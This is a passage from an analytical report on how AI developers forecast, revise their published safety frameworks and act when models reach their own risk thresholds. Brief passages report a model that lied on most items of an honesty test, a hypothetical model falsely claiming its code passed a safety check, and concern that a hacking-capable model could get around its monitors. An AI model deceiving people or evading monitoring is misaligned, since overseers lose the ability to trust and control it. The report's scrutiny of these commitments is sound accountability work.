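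Some companies stop forecasting for innocent reasons. When American tariffs unsettled markets in April 2025, Delta Air Lines withdrew its forecast for the year and the car dealer CarMax dropped the timeline for its goals, both citing uncertainty (Fortune, 2025). Houston and colleagues found that firms were more likely to stop if their earnings were hard to predict, if few of their competitors gave guidance, or if they had new top managers. Amazon has never forecast its earnings per share and has done very well, so a lack of forecasts is weak evidence of poor performance. A company that stopped because of uncertainty will probably start again once conditions settle, while one that is hiding poor performance will probably wait until its results improve.

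Earnings guidance is therefore better evidence than the prediction markets that leaders avoid records that make them look bad. These companies had already done the work of setting up their forecasts, and many stopped issuing them when the results became unfavorable. An AI developer's forecast log would therefore be much more useful if the company promised at the start to keep it for a fixed number of years. Without that promise, the company could stop publishing when its predictions began to fail.

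### What AI developers forecast

No major AI developer appears to publish a regular log of forecasts with probabilities and scores. OpenAI has come close at least once. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company said it had used much smaller models to predict how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, and had registered the predictions before training finished. Most were accurate, though OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. This was a real test, but the public saw the predictions only when OpenAI published the results, and they concerned programming skill rather than danger.

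Later that year, OpenAI also planned to forecast danger. According to the research group Epoch AI, the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". Such forecasts would give it time to build safeguards before a model needed them. OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025. The company does not seem to have published any such forecasts with dates and probabilities, so outsiders can't tell whether it abandoned the plan or carried it out in private.

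In February 2025 OpenAI published a warning, without numbers, that its models were close to being able to help beginners create known biological threats and that it expected them to reach its threshold "in the near future". In July OpenAI began treating a new model as though it had reached the threshold. The warning was right, and other people could use it to prepare. But "the near future" could have meant three months or three years, so the forecast would have been almost impossible to call wrong.

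Outsiders made more precise forecasts about the same thing. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, collected predictions from 421 people about what would happen during 2025, including whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating in 2025? | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
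|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Models acting on their own, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | None | None |

The three forecasts that can be scored have an average squared error of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions provide little evidence of anyone's skill, but the table shows that this kind of forecast can be written and scored, and OpenAI's own staff were in a much better position to make it. The fourth forecast can't be scored because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. A company that controls the scale can make other people's forecasts impossible to score, as well as its own, even if it doesn't intend to.

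A developer could have good reasons for keeping some forecasts private. A prediction that its next model will double the model's score on a difficult test might reveal its plans to competitors. Varian's worry about inside information is less of an obstacle, because it arises when only some people can see a forecast, and publishing would show it to everyone. Neither reason applies to a prediction such as "there is a 30% chance that someone will publish a way round our new safeguard within 60 days", which would take minutes to write and reveal almost nothing to competitors.

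### Four predictions by AI leaders

AI leaders are not shy about predicting the future. They do it constantly in interviews and online, often with dates.

In March 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote on X, "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year." He didn't say how to measure this. AI systems could already recall more facts than any person, so if that counts as smarter, the prediction was true when he made it. But "smarter" ordinarily means that an AI would have to match people at nearly everything that takes intelligence. By that standard Musk was wrong, at least about the date. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, the best score on a test of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, was 72.6%.

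Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". Neither outcome could have proved this prediction wrong, because "may" allows for both. If he had given a probability, such as 70%, the prediction could have been scored once people agreed on what counts as a material change.

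In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant. The most natural reading is all software, and that figure is very unlikely to have reached 90% by September, since the chief executives of Google and Microsoft said that spring that AI was writing roughly 30% of the code at their companies. In October Amodei said that the prediction had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, which only Anthropic can confirm. If he had specified Anthropic's code in March, and the company had published how it counted, this could have been an impressive success.

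OpenAI set its best-known target in October 2025, when Altman announced internal goals of having "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said that "we may totally fail at this goal" but that the public ought to know about it. He deserves credit for naming a month and admitting that the company might miss it. But the announcement did not list the tasks the intern had to complete, specify how much human help it could have, or name anyone outside OpenAI to judge the result. The word "intern" does not set a clear standard either, since human interns do anything from tidying data to writing important papers. September 2026 has passed, and outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether OpenAI met the goal.

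A goal is also different from a forecast. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz, Google told its staff to set quarterly goals they would meet about 65% of the time, so a team that missed about a third of its goals was doing what the company wanted. Altman could have turned the announcement into a forecast by adding a probability and a test, for example a 60% chance that the system would complete at least half of 20 projects OpenAI had given to human interns, with METR as the judge.

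Musk and Amodei both risked being wrong by giving dates, so the four predictions don't show leaders simply avoiding claims that could turn out to be false. Predictions of rapid progress help a company attract money and staff, and as Hanson would expect, leaders make them freely but leave out the details needed to score them. Haste could also explain the missing details, since people rarely speak in exact terms in an interview. But haste is a less convincing explanation for a written announcement, and it doesn't explain why none of the three companies has since publicly graded its leader's predictions.

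### Keeping score from outside

Some people who write about AI grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The editors say they never change a prediction's wording after publishing it, and they explain every grade.

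Like a company that grades itself, the editors have an obvious reason to be generous, and they warn readers to be suspicious of the partial marks. The latest set had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses, so the success rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 45% if they count as half. The predictions also have no probabilities, which rules out a Brier score and makes it hard to say whether 48% is good. Many were about unlikely events, and someone could have done better by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. The record is still useful because it shows that the editors tend to be right about the direction of events but expect them too early. In the predictions up to 2024, they did worst on geopolitics and investment. Few professional investors would volunteer such a result on investment, though it is based on only four predictions.

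The AI Futures Project took a similar risk with the 2025 survey, which covered many developments that matter to its own view of AI. The median forecasts were close on most technical tests. But participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did. Neither group suffered any obvious harm from publishing its mistakes, although both have less at stake than the head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

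Some people outside the companies are less willing to have their forecasts scored. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, had implied that he was a better forecaster than the users of Metaculus without making forecasts that anyone could score. Yudkowsky has said that he fears his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that naming particular years is harmful. He has also agreed to public bets about AI with two of his critics, which most chief executives have not done. He has no AI product to sell, so reluctance to keep a forecast log isn't peculiar to AI companies.

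Some forecasters therefore want to track influential people whether or not they agree to it. Volunteers would collect predictions from interviews, posts and podcasts, and anyone could look up a person's history. This would work even if a leader refused to keep a log, but the predictions would be no more precise than the leader's original words. If Musk's "probably" had to be scored as a miss, the penalty would be 0.36 if the word were treated as 60% and 0.81 if it were treated as 90%, so the person running the tracker would be choosing much of the score. Trackers could also pick out a leader's wildest remarks and ignore the careful ones, and leaders who knew that someone was scoring them might become even vaguer.

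A tracker could reduce these problems by writing to the leader as soon as it recorded a prediction, proposing an exact wording and a probability, and publishing any correction. A leader who had spoken loosely could then easily fix the wording. The tracker could also ask other forecasters the same question that day, to provide a comparison for the leader's score. If a leader repeatedly declined to give a number but kept making predictions on stage, the effort involved would be a much weaker excuse.

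## How have AI companies rewritten their safety promises?

Safety frameworks are easier to check than a leader's loose predictions on stage, because companies write the frameworks down, date them and usually number the versions. A reader can compare an old promise with the one that replaced it.

Safety frameworks originally set out in advance when a developer would stop. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023) described a policy that specifies when continuing would be too dangerous without better protections. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its own policy by July 2026.

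### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic committed, in bold type, to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it added in a footnote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the commitment had an exception allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent.

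Anthropic had said little about the safeguards for the fourth level of danger and above. To avoid reaching the fourth level unprepared, it promised to define the tests for that level before training any model at the third. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the idea of these policies, welcomed this promise in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He also pointed out that the fourth level would need security against determined states, which he expected to be "extremely difficult to achieve".

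### Three revisions in seven months

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, kept the pause commitment but loosened many of the rules that could lead to a pause. If a model passed the self-replication test, the policy now required only more testing and faster preparation instead of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not need third-level protection. The company also stopped naming its tests in advance and asked its staff to argue that each model was far enough from a threshold. But it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and required written reports on each model's abilities and safeguards.

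Along with this revision, Anthropic disclosed four lapses from the policy's first year. Two were the late tests and the replaced tasks. In the third, staff designed the tests in one area without the promised safety margin, which was meant to allow for a sixfold increase in a model's scale. Anthropic changed or clarified the rule in all three cases. In the fourth, staff had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the company changed its practice and began tracking such gaps. A company should drop a rule that turns out to be unworkable, but when it responds to three of four lapses by changing or clarifying the rule, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the rules were unworkable or just inconvenient.

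Version 2.0 also widened the emergency exception, which had covered a reckless bad actor, to include ordinary competitors. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic left this change out of its list of the most notable ones, which it reproduces in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4.

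In version 2.1 (March 2025), Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next level in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but a company can reconsider its thresholds without publishing anything that might later constrain it. The changelog explains the change, whereas the summary on Anthropic's website mentions only the new promise. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, noticed that Anthropic had also removed a commitment to specify the safety case it would need for models that automate AI research.

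Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) followed on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of people whom third-level security must stop from stealing a model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without safeguards. The security requirement had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to every employee who had access to systems that process the weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic called the revision minor and published a marked-up copy showing the changes. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied third-level protections.

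Anthropic said the main danger at this level was that many amateurs would get help with weapons, and that they were more likely to get it by tricking the public model than from a stolen copy. That is plausible, but it does not seem to depend on anything the company learned that spring. Holden Karnofsky, who was working on the policy at the time, later wrote that some people had understood the standard to cover skilled employees with authorised access. He thought this goal was unrealistic in the time available. So the change probably brought the standard closer to what the company could achieve before the release.

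### The end of the pause commitment

Version 2.2 still plainly promised that if a new model became as capable as one that needed third-level security (ASL-3), Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contained no such promise. Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt whatever its rivals did from a more ambitious set that it recommended for the whole industry. The second set included protecting the most dangerous models from theft by foreign governments, and Anthropic wrote of these safeguards, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company kept the third-level protections already in place.

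Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem, in which no company can reach a good outcome by acting alone. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, it would lose its ability to do safety research and leave the others to set the pace of development. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still promises to delay a very advanced model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make a strong case for safety, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

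Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or far behind. The starting point matters when developers cannot see each other's safeguards. If two such developers would each match the other's safeguards, both would keep strong ones under the old rule and weak ones under the new rule.

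The four later versions made smaller changes in both directions. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, request an outside review of the company's risk assessments and approve the reviewers. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Under the new version, it had to be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thought the new wording described the danger better. It also looks like a higher bar, since a model could help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist.

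| Version | Main weakenings | Main strengthenings | How Anthropic presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Self-replication test no longer triggers safeguards; less frequent tests; wider exception for rivals' conduct | Threshold for AI research; written reports on abilities and safeguards | Long explanation that left out the wider exception |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Explanation in the changelog but not in the website summary |
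| 2.2, May 2025 | No protection required against employees with access to the weights' systems | None | "Minor" revision, with reasons and a redline |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general pause commitment; security against states only a recommendation | Regular risk assessments, including some internal models | Long explanation, no redline |
| 3.1 to 3.3, April to May 2026 | Apparently higher threshold for new weapons | More power for the trust over outside review | Short explanations and redlines |
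| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees see the complete risk assessments | Public notice when the company redacts them | Explanation in the changelog |

Every revision of Anthropic's safety policy up to 3.0 weakened part of it, and all but one also strengthened part of it. But the two kinds of change differ greatly in importance. Most of the stronger requirements are for Anthropic to write or show something, while the largest weakenings concern what it must do when a model is dangerous.

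### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was medium or lower. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI replaced these ratings with two thresholds and added that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it "may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

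OpenAI announced that clause, but its list of changes left out that it had also narrowed its requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed the omission. The same revision strengthened the framework in places, for example by adding reports on whether safeguards were good enough. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework again.

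Google DeepMind had made a similar move two months before OpenAI. In its February 2025 revision, the company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025 it removed the "2x" from its threshold for AI progress, but added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models.

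Meta's February 2025 framework built a comparison with rivals into its risk thresholds. A model reached a dangerous level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that offered the same dangerous help as a competitor's would not count. Anthropic had ruled out that excuse in 2023. Meta did, however, promise to stop development at the highest level of risk. The unannounced edit that Zhu found narrowed the framework further.

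xAI began with much less. According to Gallagher, its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version appeared in August, six months after the deadline xAI had accepted at Seoul. The fuller version was a real improvement, since it included a number that outsiders could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK.

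By April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all made some of their safeguards depend on what rivals did. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, all three can now cite their own policies as a reason to do less. Competition explains this well, but so does the protection from blame that Scharfstein and Stein found in acting like others, because a company that lowers its safeguards looks less bad when its rivals have reserved the right to do the same. The April 2026 revisions by Google DeepMind and Meta, which strengthened more commitments than they weakened, show that companies do not always follow each other in weakening safeguards.

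### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

AI companies have also made safety promises outside their frameworks. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run models.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the fifth of compute it was promised and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

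OpenAI's promise was hard to check because the company had not published how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, or how it would spread the 20% over the four years it had given the project. If it had secured 100 units, it had promised the team 20, or five a year when divided evenly. If its total grew to 400 units within a year, five units would be little more than 1% of that. OpenAI could have kept to this schedule and still left researchers who expected a fifth of all its computing power feeling cheated.

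*Fortune*'s account suggests that OpenAI failed to keep its promise even on the narrow reading, but only the company has the figures. Cost and competition are enough to explain the failure, since any chip the team used could not also train or run a product, but they don't explain why OpenAI left the figures out. A promise in a blog post has no version number, so when it lapses there may be no new text to compare with the old one.

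### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it more fully than anyone else. He helped METR develop and promote these policies in 2023, and argued for them in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for a rewrite the next month. He is also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral source, but several of his arguments are awkward for the company.

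Karnofsky says the old rules distorted how Anthropic judged its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to pause or slow down alone, at enormous cost. Gallagher also reports that Karnofsky felt great pressure to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities. Karnofsky doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but he expected it to grow, and thought staff would describe risks more honestly if doing so did not shut down their work.

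The safeguards at the highest levels were also infeasible. People generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years its models might well have the abilities that would trigger this requirement. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

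A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed the world into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because he expects a long period in which a company can prove neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic's experience testing its models for biological weapons risk supports him. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. In 2024 Karnofsky had said that one advantage of if-then commitments was that people could adopt them without agreeing on whether the danger was near, but it turned out that people could also disagree about whether the condition had been met.

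Karnofsky thinks the old policy partly worked. It got many parts of the company to work together on stopping users from getting help with weapons, which he doubts they would have done otherwise. He concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

He answers the charge of breaking a promise by saying that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The early versions had exceptions, and METR's original explanation allowed a developer to continue in some circumstances if careless rivals were pressing ahead, as long as the developer openly said its work was no longer safe. He accepts that Anthropic gave many people the impression that its commitment was firmer, and that the company is responsible for this.

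Karnofsky's last argument bears most directly on legible track records. He says that if people treat every loosened rule as dishonourable, companies will become afraid to make mistakes, admit them or fix them. He would rather critics asked whether each change was good. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had expected people to treat revisions this way. This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of blame can discourage clear promises, because it comes from someone who helped design such a policy. Unlike Hanson's theory, Karnofsky's argument is also about the risk of being stuck with bad rules, in addition to the risk of looking bad.

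### What the critics answered

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for saying openly and in advance that it would not keep its promise. He still thought this broke the promise, because people had relied on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that they were "very clear" and pointed to the bold type. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move.

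Another employee, Drake Thomas, supports the new version but agreed that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more "ironclad" than they were. He said this showed poor judgement and deserved criticism. He also said that staff across the company could join early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. So the company published two more versions with a pause commitment while some of its staff were considering whether to drop it. Such a decision takes time, but outsiders were relying on the promise without knowing it was in doubt.

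Mowshowitz replies to the argument about dishonour that public anger was the only thing enforcing the policy, since no court could make Anthropic pause. If nobody minds when a company drops a voluntary commitment, the commitment is little more than a statement of what the company currently intends. Habryka separates two questions that Karnofsky tends to treat as one. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for having promised it.

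This view seems better. A lender can agree that a borrower was sensible to default and still charge more for the next loan. This view is also compatible with Karnofsky's concern, since critics can be less harsh with a company that admits early that it won't keep a promise than with one they catch breaking it.

Another possible remedy for the pressure Karnofsky describes is to let someone other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, compares AI with accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and no public company sets the rules for its own audit. Anthropic instead removed the consequence of crossing a threshold, which relieved the pressure on its staff but also removed the protection. Chris Painter of METR worried that without a clear tripwire, danger could build up slowly without ever setting off an alarm,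 as happened with the shuttle's damaged seals.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later changed their minds. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which would leave it behind its rivals. It could keep the commitment but use its exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment openly, which they thought was the best option. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They add that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

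Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Leading developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not pay for models that a company may refuse to sell. Hermle and Leicht gave no date or probability, but 19 months later Anthropic dropped the most inconvenient part of its policy. Their prediction was less accurate for the rest of the policy, because Anthropic built and kept the third-level safeguards even though they took a great deal of work across the company and sometimes annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests.

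### Learning from a mistake or escaping a test?

Competition best explains why Anthropic ended its pause commitment. The company dropped the promise that could have slowed it down, kept or expanded the reports that would not, and offered to match its rivals if they became more careful. Gallagher reaches the same conclusion, writing that the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone". Legal risk explains little, since Anthropic had already put its legal duties in a separate document.

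Anthropic revised its promises partly because of what it learned. It could hardly have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests for biological weapons would turn out to be. But within weeks of the policy's first version, Christiano already expected security against states to be extremely difficult, so the company did not need two years of experience to discover that. The difference two years later was that the requirement was closer to taking effect.

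Fear of exposure is a weaker explanation, at least for version 3.0. Anthropic could have kept its promise and avoided embarrassment by defining the fourth level so that it was easy to meet. The company said it had considered this but that doing so would undermine the spirit of the policy. Its leaders instead accepted a wave of bad publicity. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, admitted that "we misjudged what the environment would look like", but Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, denied making any kind of U-turn. The smaller revisions look more like attempts to avoid exposure, particularly the wider exception Anthropic left off its list in 2024 and the security standard it narrowed eight days before a release.

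When a company changes a threshold as a model approaches it, the timing suggests that the company may be avoiding its commitment. It doesn't prove this, because that is also when the company learns most about the threshold, including whether it is ambiguous. For example, from March 2025, a model reached the first stage of Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that stage, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the stage.

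Only the second stage remained, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. Stein-Perlman quotes the 2025 definition, which quantified this. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power, a measure combining more chips with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of growth in one would be 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold.

Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 and rewrote it in July. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly helps double the pace of progress compared with both the expected rate and the fastest earlier rate. Anthropic also decided that AI does not count if it only keeps progress steady. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI keeps it at that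 usual pace, the model has not reached the threshold even though AI has doubled the pace.

There is a case for each of these changes. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, not steady progress. It explained its reasoning and said the threshold had been hard to define. But a threshold that once referred to one junior employee now refers to the whole research staff, and Anthropic dropped the stage that was easier to reach just as it was finding it hard to say its models were below it.

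Developers could make such cases much easier to judge by applying the old rule one last time. When a company replaces a threshold or a security standard, it could publish how its newest model or current security performs against both the old and new versions, and whether the old one would have required a delay. A company that changed the rule because of something it had learned would lose little by doing this, since it already has the old test and a reason for thinking it was wrong. If the old rule would have stopped the next release, readers would know that the revision had made the release possible and could judge the company's reasons accordingly.

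## What do AI companies do when a model reaches their own limits?

A company can rewrite a threshold before a model reaches it. But between May 2025 and September 2026, models at four companies reached a threshold at least five times while the old promise was still in force. In these cases, outsiders can see whether the promise affected what the company did.

### Anthropic could not rule out the danger

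Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to apply third-level protections to any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction. If its staff could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Anthropic first applied this rule in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet, according to the model's system card. A plan still falls far short of a weapon, and Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. But it could not rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 with the third-level protections, including filters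 to block help with weapons and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights.

The main objection is that Anthropic had narrowed the security standard eight days earlier, which made part of its promise easier to keep. The company kept the revised promise, but outsiders can't tell whether the earlier wording would have delayed the release.

Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Nobody outside the company could repeat the trial or inspect its security. The lack of outside checks matters less than usual for the decision to switch the protections on, because Anthropic chose the more expensive option when its evidence was unclear, but it matters more for whether the protections were good enough.

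### xAI released a model that failed its honesty test

xAI's promise in August 2025 was much simpler. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers to a neutral question with what it answers when the prompt gives it a reason to lie. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%.

xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit didn't apply. There is something to this, since a coding assistant has fewer occasions than a chatbot to mislead people about the world. But xAI could have written that exception into the framework it had published a week before. Gallagher also objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model, because it acts on a computer instead of just answering questions. A model that falsely reported that its code had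 passed a safety check could do real damage before anyone noticed.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just inside the limit. If a test has 1,000 questions, luck alone will often move a score by one or two percentage points, so a 49% is hard to distinguish from a 51%. The 71.9% was far too high for luck to explain. A company that took the limit seriously would want a margin below it, much as Anthropic had once promised to test with a safety margin.

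This was the easiest of the five decisions to check because xAI had published both the limit and the score, so anyone could compare them and see the problem on the day of the release. xAI does not appear to have named the person who approved the release. The company's openness makes fear of exposure a less likely explanation, because a leader who feared the comparison could have left the score out. More likely, xAI didn't expect the comparison to do it much harm.

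### OpenAI found its own wording ambiguous

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives this rating to models that remove existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The protections it requires for such models include safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing something its developers did not intend. These safeguards apply to "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was concerned that a model good at hacking might get around the systems that monitor it.

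OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards. According to Gallagher, the company acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that OpenAI had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

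The framework's wording slightly supports OpenAI, because its description of the danger mentions misaligned hacking "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But the list of required safeguards beside that description doesn't include this condition. The April 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered this kind of safeguard, so at least one reader had noticed the requirement long before it became inconvenient.

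Another part of the framework weakens OpenAI's case more. In an appendix, OpenAI listed arguments it could use to show that it had dealt with misalignment. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and the suggested evidence is a set of tests showing this. The framework therefore allowed OpenAI's argument, but the company was supposed to demonstrate it. If OpenAI had no good test, it could not do so, and Adler and Mowshowitz therefore seem to be right.

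The framework also leaves the final decision to OpenAI's chief executive or their designee. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders could read the rule and OpenAI's admission, but they did not know how widely the company was using the model internally, which determined whether the requirement applied. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

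### Google pointed to an older evaluation

On 12 February, a week after OpenAI's release, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. Google had committed to new safety evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles. This was a large increase from the 45.1% Google had reported for the previous Deep Think in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%, though that comparison is slightly unfair because Deep Think spends longer on each problem.

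Google published no new risk evaluation with the Deep Think update. When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also run further safety evaluations and that these supported the decision to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week after the update, with a separate model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model from the start. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

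A high score on abstract puzzles suggests that someone should check whether a model has become better at helping with weapons or cyberattacks, though it does not show that the model has. Google had promised to check, and it may have kept that promise. The commitment Gallagher quotes is to run evaluations, and the second reply indicates that Google ran some. If so, Google could have answered the question by publishing them or by describing which dangers they covered.

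On the first day, outsiders could see the jump in performance but not the evaluations, and they couldn't confirm which model was running. Google's two replies also fit together badly, because a company that believes the old tests still apply has less reason to run new ones. Haste could explain this as well as concealment could, since the full model card arrived within a week. Whatever the reason, Google asked people to take the existence and results of its tests on trust.

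### OpenAI slowed down Astra

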